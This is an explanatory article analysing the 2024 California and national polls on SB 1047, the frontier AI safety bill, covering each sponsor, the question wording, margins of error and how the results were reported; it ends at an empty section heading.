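# The 2024 Polls of California Voters on SB 1047 and the Dispute over Their Wording

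## The bill, the sponsors of the polls, and how to read a survey question

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. While the bill was pending, groups on both sides paid for polls of voters. Support among likely California voters was 77% in one poll and 28% in another less than three months later, and each side blamed the other's questions for the difference.

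### What the bill would have required

The bill applied only to developers of "covered models". These were AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than a set threshold, plus versions fine-tuned (trained further for a new purpose) at a cost of more than $10 million. A startup or university that spent less had essentially no duties under the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) treats the claim that these smaller developers did have duties as potentially the most widespread error about the bill.

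SB 1047 targeted what it called critical harms. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists as examples the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mass-casualty events, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not cover deepfakes, discrimination or lost jobs, and Wiener pointed critics who cared about those issues to other bills.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol, guard the model against theft and misuse, and build in a way to shut down every copy under its control. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and put safeguards in place. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted protocol,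 give the state's Attorney General access to the full version, and keep that version for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance once a year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers among employees and contractors, required developers to report safety incidents, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers. Another provision would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

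The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for any later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The bill changed while pollsters were surveying voters. Earlier versions would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to issue guidance and receive developers' certifications. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee proposed putting this office under a Board of Frontier Models. Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the Division but kept a nine-member board. They also dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take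 "reasonable care". According to Brookings, the largest change was that the Attorney General could no longer sue over careless safety practices until a critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Anthropic, one of the AI companies the bill would have regulated, had asked for that change.

According to Bustamante's legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Senate passed the first version of the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended bill 30 to 9 on 29 August. *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) quotes the veto message, in which Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

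These dates help show whether a question described the bill accurately. In early August the bill included a new state agency, so a pollster could correctly mention one. In September that wording would have been out of date, although a pollster could still correctly mention a new board.

### Who paid for the polls

In California politics, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organization that formally backs the bill and often helps write it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the national organization behind Economic Security California Action funded polling on the bill.

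The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It hired David Binder Research, a California firm that polls for campaigns, foundations and advocacy groups. After the bill had passed, Economic Security Project Action commissioned a national poll from YouGov. The group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) identifies it as a co-sponsor of the bill.

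The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded and directed, wanted AI regulation and made polling its main tool, though it was not a formal sponsor of SB 1047. In a description of itself attached to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI proposes "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and to use the results to press lawmakers to act. Shaping opinion is in tension with a pollster's job of measuring it. AIPI ran three polls on the bill alone. For a fourth, in September, Colson wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI.

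The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, opposed the bill, as did Google, Meta, OpenAI and several technology trade associations. The firm Bold Decision conducted the Chamber's poll. Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *Newsom’s scaled-back surrogate role*, reported on 28 August that the Chamber was circulating the results before the Assembly's floor vote. AIPI released its own poll the same day.

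Only one survey came from people with no stake in the outcome. Political scientists at the University of Southern California (USC), California State University, Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona put a question about SB 1047 into a long pre-election poll that also covered the presidential race and the ballot measures. They published the results on 30 September, the day after the veto.

A sponsor's interest gives it a reason to choose some facts about the bill over others when writing the question, and to publish only some of the answers. For example, the public memo for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports 77% in support but gives no figure for opposition. A sponsor's interest does not make a result false, however.

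### How to read a result

Pollsters usually publish toplines, the overall result for each question, and crosstabs, the same results split by group. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll, the topline was 59% in support, 20% opposed and 22% not sure. (The figures total 101 because of rounding.) By party, support ran from 71% among Democrats to 44% among Republicans. AIPI (2024) also released splits by age, sex and race. Each group is smaller than the whole sample, so its result is less certain.

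It also matters whom the percentages describe. Registered voters are people on the rolls, and likely voters are those a pollster expects to turn out. Each firm has its own way of identifying likely voters. David Binder Research chose people from the voter file by their voting history and then asked screening questions. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research body, starts from the whole adult population. For its September survey, *Californians and Their Government* (2024), it interviewed 1,605 adults and classed 1,071 of them as likely voters. AIPI's July toplines refer only to "California respondents", while AIPI's *New Poll*, the press release on the same survey, refers to them as "California voters".

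The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from polling a random sample instead of everyone. If a pollster took many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 would give a result within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of *n*. With 1,005 people this comes to 3.09, the margin that *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported for the Chamber's poll.

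Most samples need correcting, though. If too few young people answer, the pollster counts each of them for more than one, and this weighting makes the results noisier. The factor by which it raises the variance is the design effect. In its YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) toplines the firm prints its formula:

margin = 100 × √((1 + CV²) / *n*)

Here CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, which measures how unequal they are. YouGov's was 0.37, so the design effect was 1 + 0.37², or about 1.14, and the margin for 1,136 people was a little over 3.1 points.

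AIPI's margins of error look worse than those of the other polls. It reported ±5.2 points for 1,000 people in July and ±4.9 for its poll of 4–5 August. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have given ±3.1. If weighting accounts for the whole difference in July, the design effect was about 2.8, and the 1,000 respondents provided roughly as much information as 355 people drawn at random. The margins for the Chamber's poll, the Binder poll and the university poll all match the formula for a simple random sample, with nothing added for weighting, so a smaller reported margin in this set is not good evidence of a more precise poll.

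Sampling error cannot explain much of the dispute. The 77% and 28% results are 49 points apart, while the margin of error on the difference between those two polls, calculated from the pollsters' figures, is under 5 points. YouGov warns that its margin leaves out "non-sampling errors", such as bias in who joins a panel or answers a survey. The effect of question wording is another such error. The margin-of-error formula also assumes a random sample, which an online panel of volunteers only approximates.

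The answer choices matter too. YouGov's first question included "not sure", and 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. Its second asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. The published results show 80% for signing and 20% for rejection, with no "not sure" line. The Chamber's pollster offered "neutral", which doesn't mean the same as "not sure". Comparing net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against, partly corrects for these differences. Support in AIPI's July poll was about two points higher than in the university poll, but net support was lower, at 39 points compared with 42, because more of the university's respondents were undecided and fewer were opposed.

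### One-sided questions, message tests and push polls

Few voters had read SB 1047, so each pollster whose question survives in full had to describe it first. The Binder and Chamber questions were one-sided. Binder's listed disasters that the bill might prevent but no objections, while the Chamber's listed costs to business but no benefits. A two-sided question, like AIPI's in July, gives arguments from supporters and opponents before asking for an opinion. This is fairer, but a question writer who favors the bill may not choose the objection that its opponents consider strongest.

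A campaign can legitimately use one-sided material in a message test, a survey that tries out its arguments to see which ones move people. The Binder survey worked partly this way, and support rose from 77% to 82% after respondents heard more about the bill's core provisions. The result of a message test is misleading when a sponsor presents it as what the public already thinks.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) reserves the term "push poll" for political telemarketing "disguised as research" that aims to persuade large numbers of voters rather than measure their opinions. People often use the term more loosely for any slanted survey. In a push poll as AAPOR defines it, the caller typically asks one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue and nearly all negative (or, sometimes, all positive). The organization behind the calls goes unnamed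 or uses a false name. Callers may ring many thousands of people, without drawing a random sample.

According to AAPOR, a message test usually looks like ordinary research. It asks more than a few questions, including some about the respondent's age, education and party. The sample is random and typically includes 400 to 1,500 voters. The client may stay anonymous, since naming it could bias the answers. AAPOR treats these as rules of thumb with exceptions. It also holds message tests to the same ethical standard as any other poll: they should not contain false or misleading statements, and they should treat respondents fairly. A survey can therefore fail that standard without being a push poll.

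The narrow definition of push polling is old. According to Roll Call's *Please Don’t Call It a Push Poll* (2017), the American Association of Political Consultants condemned the practice in 1995 and AAPOR followed in 1996. The Democratic pollster Mark Mellman complained in the article that communication gets very difficult if everyone has a personal definition. People still use the term more loosely, and critics of the Chamber's survey used it in August 2024.

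### The polls of 2024

The table gives the answers to each survey's main question on the bill, in percent. A dash means that the memo or news report used for that row did not include the figure. An asterisk marks a figure calculated by subtracting support and opposition from 100. For the university poll, Korte and Gardiner confirm that the remaining respondents were undecided. The YouGov sample was national, so its result does not measure opinion in California.

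| Dates (2024) | Sponsor | Pollster | Sample and margin of error | Support | Oppose | Unsure or neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters, ±3.5 | 77 | – | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | AIPI | 1,000 California respondents, ±5.2 | 59 | 20 | 22 |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | AIPI | 1,000 voters, ±4.9 | 65 | 25 | 10* |
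| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Rosenblatt of Bold Decision | 1,005 likely voters, ±3.09 | 28 | 46 | 26 (neutral) |
| Released 28 August | AIPI | AIPI, as reported by Gardiner and Korte | California voters | 70 | – | – |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | 78 | 12 | 10 |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with questions co-written by Dean Ball | AIPI | 1,018 likely voters, ±3.5 | 62 | 25 | 13* |
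| 12–25 September | Long Beach Center for Urban Politics and Policy | USC, Cal State Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona | 1,685 likely voters, ±2.4 | 56.9 | 14.7 | 28.4* |

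## The Center for AI Safety Action Fund poll of May 2024

David Binder Research conducted the earliest of these polls for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund between 18 and 22 May 2024. It interviewed 800 likely California voters in English and Spanish. The Senate passed the first version of SB 1047 on 21 May, while the poll was under way. People answered by cell phone, by landline, or online after receiving an email or text message. The margin of error was 3.5 points.

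After a short description of a proposal, 77% of respondents supported it, and 55% of the whole sample supported it strongly. Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents, and the firm called bipartisan agreement at this level rare. Its memo gives no sample sizes for the parties. If Republicans made up a quarter of the sample, their figure had a margin of error of about 7 points, and even the low end of that range is a clear majority. Democrats and Republicans differed by nine points, compared with 27 in AIPI's July poll, which gave respondents both sides' arguments.

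The firm then told respondents more about the core provisions, and support rose five points to 82%. At least a fifth of the 23% who had not supported the proposal at first must have changed their answer. The memo omits the text of this extra information. It also omits the share opposed, so a reader can't tell whether those who switched had been opposed or unsure.

Two other questions were about AI in general. Asked whether they trusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety, 66% said no, 25% said yes and 10% were unsure. Developing AI safety regulations was an important priority for 86%, including 61% who called it very important. The memo's opening line, that "the vast majority" of voters call action a very high priority, is looser than these figures. The survey also asked about AI without comparing it with other issues, which makes it easy to call AI important. When the Latino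 Community Foundation (2024) asked 902 Latino voters in California to name the top issues facing the country, they overwhelmingly named living costs, housing and jobs.

### The tested paragraph, clause by clause

The three-sentence description that drew 77% support begins with the companies affected, "California companies developing the next generation of most powerful AI systems". "Next generation" was fair, because the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power behind any model that existed in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). "California companies" is less exact, because the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a developer as anyone who trains a covered model, wherever the company has its offices.

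Those companies would have "to test for safety risks before releasing them". This matches the duty to assess, before using or releasing a model, whether it could cause a critical harm. But the version that the Senate passed that week in May had a "limited duty exemption", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A developer could claim it before training a model by determining that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. In June, the Assembly committee proposed removing this exemption, so the pollster's description fit the later bill better than the one before the Senate in May.

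The next sentence gives three examples of "catastrophic harm to society": disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons. The bill named biological weapons, where their creation or use led to mass casualties. It named neither the grid nor the financial system, but both plausibly fall under its definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would badly damage the state's security, economy or public health. The bill set a threshold for cyberattacks on such systems of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The pollster conveyed that threshold only through the word "catastrophic". The three examples are probably the most persuasive words in the description, because most people would want to prevent all of them.

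If testing revealed such a danger, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The June version of the bill uses the same phrase, which weakens any suspicion that the pollster chose "reasonable" because it is hard to oppose. The final text has developers take "reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model or using it commercially if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A respondent would naturally picture a company fixing a problem and then releasing its product, but under the bill some products might never have been released. This is arguably the poll's most important omission, because the prohibition could have hurt companies and their customers more than anything else in the bill.

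Finally, a company that failed to test or add safeguards "could be held accountable" by the Attorney General. This wording was mild, given that penalties could reach tens of millions of dollars. In the June version of the bill, the Attorney General could also ask a court to order a model deleted.

The poll's description of the bill left out much of its content, including the written safety protocol, the shutdown capability, the outside audits and the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also left out the Frontier Model Division, which would have advised the Attorney General on violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Not every omission helped the sponsor, since the missing protection for whistleblowers and public computing cluster for researchers would probably have won the bill some support. But the description mentioned no costs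 and none of the reasons people had given for opposing the bill.

### How "the proposal" became SB 1047

The memo refers to "the proposal" and "the proposed legislation" without giving the bill's number or naming the client. The number and the client's name both appeared a month later, on 21 June, in Politico's California Playbook newsletter. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* led with a letter against the bill from the startup investor Y Combinator, signed by more than 140 founders. They warned that California could lose AI talent and companies, that developers could be liable when others misused their models, and that the bill's language was vague. The newsletter then covered the bill's supporters, who said the public was on their side, and reported that 77 percent of likely voters "support SB 1047".

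The identification was correct, because the description plainly fits SB 1047 and a sponsor of the bill had paid for the survey. Omitting the bill's name may even have been the more neutral choice, since its official title begins "Safe and Secure Innovation". But the identification left out that the 77% supported the proposal as three sentences had just described it to them. Some of them may never have heard of SB 1047 and might not have recognized it in the next day's news. The newsletter also contrasted the figure with the founders' letter, although the published question included none of the founders' arguments.

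Citations of the poll dropped more of its context over the summer. In September Economic Security Project Action cited "77% of California voters favoring the bill", although the poll covered only likely voters. The group also put distrust of technology companies at "over two-thirds", although the poll's figure was 66%, slightly under two-thirds. On the day of the veto the bill's three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It listed 77% of California voters, a figure based on answers to a survey question in May, as part of the "broad bipartisan coalition" behind the bill, along with unions, academics and employees of AI companies.

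The same release quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warning that AI might soon disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The pollster's description of the bill gave the same three examples, in the same order and almost word for word, so it closely matched the campaign's argument for the bill, whichever came first.

### The national repeat in September

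YouGov put nearly the same paragraph to 1,136 registered voters nationwide on 11–13 September, for Economic Security Project Action. In an added opening sentence, the firm told respondents that California's legislature had recently passed the bill and that it could have national effects because so many AI companies were based there. The rest was the Binder paragraph with "bill" in place of "proposal". The poll found that 78% supported the bill (54% strongly and 24% somewhat), 12% opposed it (7% strongly), and 10% were not sure.

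By September, part of the paragraph was out of date. Respondents still read that a company could be held accountable if it failed to test, although the August amendments had largely limited penalties to cases of actual or imminent harm. The question therefore made enforcement sound somewhat stronger than it was.

Total support differed by one point between the two polls, within the margin of error of about 4.7 points for that difference. Strong support also differed by one point. Different firms conducted the polls almost four months apart, surveying different populations and using different methods of reaching people. The 77% result was therefore not peculiar to one sample or firm. Nearly four in five people who read the polls' paragraph about the bill tend to support what it describes.

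Repeating a question cannot show that it is fair, however. Suppose a balanced description would get *t* percent support and the poll's wording adds *w* points. Each survey that uses this wording then measures *t* + *w*, so two results near 77 are consistent with *t* = 77 and *w* = 0, but also with *t* = 57 and *w* = 20. To measure *w*, a pollster has to give different wordings to random halves of one sample.

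Economic Security Project Action nevertheless presented the national result as consistent with the California one and with a third figure, the 75% support for SB 1047 among Latino voters in the Latino Community Foundation poll. The third figure would be stronger evidence if the question had used different wording, but the foundation's announcement discusses AI regulation only in general terms. It reports that eight in ten would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favored regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy", a description that, too, mentions no drawbacks.

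### Dropping "not sure"

In its second question, YouGov told respondents that the bill was heading to Governor Newsom, who had until 30 September to sign or veto it, and asked whether he should "sign it or reject it". The published results, which had no "not sure" option, were 80% for signing and 20% for rejecting. Economic Security Project Action reported the 80% in its headline as support for SB 1047.

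The headline figure was two points higher than support on the first question, but opposition rose eight points, from 12% to 20%, so net support fell from 66 points to 60. YouGov reports 1,136 answers to each question, so nobody dropped out in between. If everyone who had given an opinion stuck to it, the undecided tenth of the sample split four to one against signing. One plausible reason is that people who are unsure about a new law would rather keep things as they are. The toplines aren't enough to confirm that split, since some supporters may have balked at telling the governor to sign while more of the undecided came to favor signing.

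A poll that tries to predict a vote can reasonably leave out "not sure," because a ballot offers only yes and no. In its *California Issues Poll 2022 Results*, the USC Schwarzenegger Institute (2022) gave no "don't know" choice on ballot propositions, though respondents could skip the question. Newsom also had to decide one way or the other on SB 1047. But the Action Fund poll's respondents were not going to vote on the bill, and the second question gave those who were unsure no way to express that opinion.

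The effect can be much larger when more people are undecided. In the university poll that USC helped to run in September, 56.9% of likely voters supported the bill and 14.7% opposed it. Excluding the undecided changes those figures to 79.5% and 20.5%, almost exactly YouGov's 80 to 20. A reader who saw only the headline numbers, 57% and 80%, would think the polls disagreed far more than they did.

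### An accurate description and a one-sided one

The sponsors' best defense of the paragraph is that it states the bill's central duty correctly. Outsiders with no stake in the poll described the bill in much the same way. In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) wrote in Fortune that companies would have had to run safety tests on large models and take steps to limit any risks they found. Three sentences cannot cover a bill of more than twenty pages, and the testing requirement is probably the most important thing for voters to know about SB 1047. The sponsors could also argue that leaving out the costs did little harm because the costs were small. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and noted that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

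The two sides disagreed about the size of those costs. Christian Grose, a political scientist at USC who worked on the university poll, said the bill had divided Democratic officials, who weighed the need for safety rules against the fear of driving away innovation and jobs. The Binder and YouGov respondents were told only about the need for safety rules. Even if each statement they read was true, the statements together could still push them toward support, and Kaufman (2018) notes strong evidence that wording affects answers about policy. When AIPI gave arguments from both sides in July, support was 59%, although the samples differed as well as the wording.

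The paragraph's accuracy answers the charge that it is false but not the charge that it is one-sided, which matters more for the way the sponsors used the number. The 77% is decent evidence that likely voters wanted powerful AI systems tested before release. It doesn't show whether they would still have backed SB 1047 after hearing from its opponents, which the firm knew how to test. David Binder Research's *Delaware Voter Survey* (2025), for the Consumer Federation of America, asked voters about a corporate law bill after a brief description, and again after arguments from supporters and opponents. Opposition, the result the firm reported for its client, was high both times. The public memo on the California survey includes no such test.

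## The AI Policy Institute polls of July and August 2024

Respondents to the Action Fund's poll read nothing against the bill before giving an opinion. AIPI's respondents read arguments from both sides, and most of them supported SB 1047 anyway. In the three polls that AIPI ran on its own, support was 59% on 9 July, 65% on 4–5 August, and 70% in results that came out on 28 August. (AIPI also published a 70% figure for early August, but that was the share who agreed with the supporters' arguments, which was a separate question.)

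AIPI recruited the 1,000 respondents for its July poll through online panels, all in one day. It weighted the sample by education, gender, race, 2020 vote and "survey engagement". The first two polls were in English only.

### How AIPI put each side's case

The July question first described SB 1047 as a proposed law that would require companies developing advanced AI to "conduct safety tests" and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Two sentences gave the supporters' case that future models might help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, so California had to make sure developers took precautions. Three sentences gave the opponents' case that the policy would harm AI innovation in California, that its supporters were "fear mongering", and that it would create needless red tape and push companies out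 of the state. The opponents' case also included the claim that the policy might hurt small developers and open-source developers (who let anyone download and modify their software) most.

AIPI's wording gave both sides a fair amount of space, with 47 words for supporters' arguments and 55 for opponents', which came last. It included one opposing argument that the bill's backers considered false. But it left out the bill's $100 million threshold, so respondents had no way to judge the claim about small developers.

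The content of the two sides' arguments was less balanced. The supporters' argument cited biological weapons, a danger that is easy to picture, while the opponents' cited red tape. AIPI gave no figure for penalties or any other cost. It also made the bill sound milder than it was at the time by mentioning liability only for harm that had already happened. The July version would still have let the Attorney General sue a careless developer before any harm occurred.

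The line about fear mongering is the oddest choice, because it concerns the supporters' motives and a voter learns nothing from it about what the bill would do. It may also sound flippant to someone who has just read about biological weapons. Some opponents did make this accusation. Brian Chau blamed the bill on the "baseless, non-empirical concerns" of billionaires who believe in human extinction in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a From the New World post about the August amendments.

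Chau's post quotes stronger objections from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat. She argued that there was little evidence for the bill, that it would harm open-source development by making developers liable for what others did with their models, that its thresholds had no basis in science, and that catastrophic risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, were a federal matter. Of these objections, AIPI's question included only a weak version of the one about open source.

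The argument for federal regulation might have reduced support for the bill somewhat. When Bold Decision (2024) polled likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, 51% thought the federal level was best for AI safety policy and 25% preferred the state level. AIPI asked in July whether California should lead on regulating AI, and 57% said it should. But the only alternative, which 16% chose, was that California should "avoid harsh regulations on AI", so voters who wanted strict federal rules had no good option.

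### The critics' case and AIPI's reply

AIPI's results give some support to the charge that it chose weak arguments for the opponents. Later in the July survey, it repeated both sides' arguments and asked respondents which they agreed with more. Only 16% chose the opponents' arguments, although 20% had opposed the bill, so at least a fifth of those opposed did not choose them. In early August, 25% opposed the bill and 16% chose the opponents' arguments, so more than a third of those opposed did not. Some of these people may have been unsure, but the results are also what one would expect if AIPI had missed some of the reasons people opposed the bill.

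Opponents also dismissed the polls as biased because groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted them, according to Lovely (2024) in *Californians Want Controls on AI*, an opinion piece for The Guardian. Lovely answered that years of national polls had consistently found that people worry about AI, favor regulation and don't trust companies to police themselves. Those national polls make majority support for the bill believable, but they can't show whether support was 59%, 70% or something lower.

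In September, AIPI acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" and wrote new questions with the skeptic Dean Ball. The new wording added information about audits, a state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. It also included the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, and dropped the line about fear mongering. With these changes, 62% still supported the bill.

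A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill also defended AIPI, telling The American Prospect that it "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", while granting that people could argue about which ones it should have used. This was limited praise, because the strategist was comparing AIPI's question with the Chamber's one-sided question.

### Supporting a bill and wanting it passed

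AIPI asked its July respondents in several ways what they thought of the bill. The table shows the results in percent, and the last column excludes those who were not sure.

| July question | For the bill | Against | Not sure | For, among those who chose a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do you support or oppose it? | 59 | 20 | 22 | 75 |
| Whose arguments do you most agree with? | 57 | 16 | 27 | 78 |
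| Should Newsom sign or veto it? | 52 | 14 | 34 | 79 |
| Should your legislators vote for or against it? | 47 | 15 | 38 | 76 |

Support fell by 12 points between the first question and the one about legislators, from a majority to a minority. Opposition also fell, as people moved to "not sure". In every version, about three-quarters or more of the people who chose a side supported the bill.

Respondents were less sure how their legislators should vote than whether they supported the bill, even though by then they had answered eight questions about separate provisions and read both sides' arguments a second time. One plausible explanation is that the first question asks whether something sounds like a good idea, whereas telling a legislator how to vote takes more confidence. Independents were the most hesitant. While 51% supported the bill, only 38% wanted their legislators to vote for it,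 and 48% were not sure.

The five-point difference between the last two rows of the table came almost entirely from Democrats. Of the Democrats polled, 56% wanted legislators to vote for the bill and 66% wanted Newsom to sign it. The figures for Republicans were 39% and 38%. The question about signing named a Democratic governor and was premised on the legislature having already passed the bill. Either detail could have reassured Democrats who knew little else about the bill.

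AIPI also asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive in regulating AI, just right or not aggressive enough. The published answers did not include "not sure". "Just right" got 60%, "not aggressive enough" 25% and "too aggressive" 14%. Since 34% had just said they were unsure whether Newsom should sign the bill, at least 20% of the sample must have been unsure about that and still called the bill just right or not aggressive enough. Many of them probably chose "just right" as the closest option to "don't know". The 60% is therefore poor evidence that voters had considered how strict the bill was.

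Nearly half of respondents (47%) said their representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that representative and 16% said it would make them more likely to vote against.

The eight provisions polled better individually than the bill did as a whole. Support was 74% for safety measures against hazardous capabilities, 73% for a package of cybersecurity, testing and risk management, 73% for an emergency shutdown capability, 70% for liability, 67% for testing for catastrophic harm, and 59% for having cloud companies track who builds AI models. Support was lowest for the public computing platform (54%) and the Frontier Model Division (53%), and about a third of respondents were unsure about each. No provision drew more than 13% opposition, while 20% opposed the bill itself.

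The provision questions included no counterarguments, which probably explains part of this. Some were also inexact. The liability question was about holding developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms their models caused, but it left out the condition that the developer had failed to take precautions. The shutdown question referred to copies of a model in the developer's "position", presumably a slip for "possession". The word "possession" mattered to open-source developers because it limited the duty to copies they still controlled.

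### The tech-worker result

Supporters of the bill emphasized its popularity among tech workers. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 64% of respondents who worked in the tech industry supported the bill and 17% opposed it. *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, repeated both figures. By the time of the Assembly vote in August, Wiener's office was saying in a California State Senate press release that tech workers were "even more likely" than the general public to support the bill.

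The crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute give no number of tech workers, but a reader can work out roughly how many there were. On the Frontier Model Division, support was 53% overall, 51% among people outside tech and 71% among tech workers. If *f* is the tech workers' share of the weighted sample, then

51(1 − *f*) + 71*f* = 53,

which gives *f* = 0.10, or about 100 people. The published percentages are rounded, and checking the other questions in the same way puts the share between about 8% and 14%.

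The margin of error for 100 people is about 10 points in a simple random sample, or about 16 if weighting increased it by the same proportion as for the full sample. The bill had the support of 64% of tech workers and 58% of everyone else. That six-point difference is within the margin of error, so the poll does not show that tech workers were more favorable than other people. Supporters did outnumber opponents among tech workers, because their 47-point lead is too large for sampling error to explain. However, "works in tech" could cover people who had nothing to do with AI.

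The group's answers also varied widely from question to question. While 64% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, only 46% wanted their legislators to vote for it. The bill's central requirement was testing large models for catastrophic harm, which 23% of tech workers opposed, compared with 9% of other respondents.

AIPI's press release got some of the numbers wrong. It reported that 73% of voters and 70% of tech workers supported testing for catastrophic harm, but those are the results for emergency shutdown. The correct figures for testing are 67% and 60%. It also reported tech workers' support for liability as 60%, their figure for testing, instead of the 73% in the crosstabs. These look like copying errors, since one of them made the bill look less popular. The release also said support was "even higher" than 59% among independents, when it was 51%, and left out the 44% support among Republicans.

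### Anthropic's proposed amendments

In early August the dispute was partly about which version of the bill should pass. Anthropic wanted changes, and AIPI asked voters about several of them. AIPI reported that respondents heard arguments for and against before answering. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

| Issue | Stricter option, % | Looser option, % | Neither, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
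| The bill overall | Good policy as it is: 55 | Make it less strict: 23 | 22 |
| Enforcement | Enforce standards before any harm: 69 | Liability only after catastrophic harm: 17 | 14 |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad, including contractors: 69 | Narrow, direct employees only: 17 | 14 |
| Frontier Model Division | Keep it: 56 | Remove it: 16 | 28 |
| Redactions in published safety protocols | Forbid them: 51 | Allow them: 25 | 24 |

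AIPI's Daniel Colson concluded that Californians "oppose Anthropic's attempts to water it down" and spoke of an "undeniable public mandate" for the existing version. The answers show that respondents preferred the stricter option whenever AIPI offered one, but it is doubtful that they made five separate judgments about the design of the law.

A respondent who wanted the public to be safe could reasonably have chosen either answer to the question about redactions. A redacted safety document sounds like a cover-up to someone who distrusts technology companies, but a full safety and security protocol might describe how a developer guards its model, and publishing that could help thieves. AIPI's summary of the question doesn't mention a compromise like the one in the final bill, which gave only the Attorney General the full version.

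The Frontier Model Division was harder still, because it existed only on paper and few respondents could have heard of it before the survey. In July AIPI described it in one line, as a body to oversee developers' compliance with safety requirements, and 34% were unsure. Respondents who chose to keep it most likely wanted somebody in government to check on the companies. When the August amendments dropped the Division but kept a board, even people who followed the bill closely disagreed about what had happened. The bill's sponsor advertised the Division's elimination, while Chau, in From the New World, wrote that it had gone "in name only". AIPI's 56% doesn't show whether voters would have minded the switch.

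The enforcement question is the most useful of the set because an ordinary person can understand the choice between acting before a disaster and acting after one. But the phrase "before any potential harm occurs" is easy to agree with, and AIPI's summary mentions no drawback to acting early, such as lawsuits against developers whose models had hurt nobody.

The legislature went against the majorities in AIPI's polls on the Division, on redactions and largely on early enforcement, although it kept the protection for contractors. AIPI's main question was too general to reflect these changes. According to The American Prospect, the late-August survey opened with the same one-sentence description of the bill as the July survey, and that sentence fit the amended bill at least as well as the original. So the 70% who supported the bill in late August were not choosing between the original and the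 weaker amended version.

### Whether support was rising

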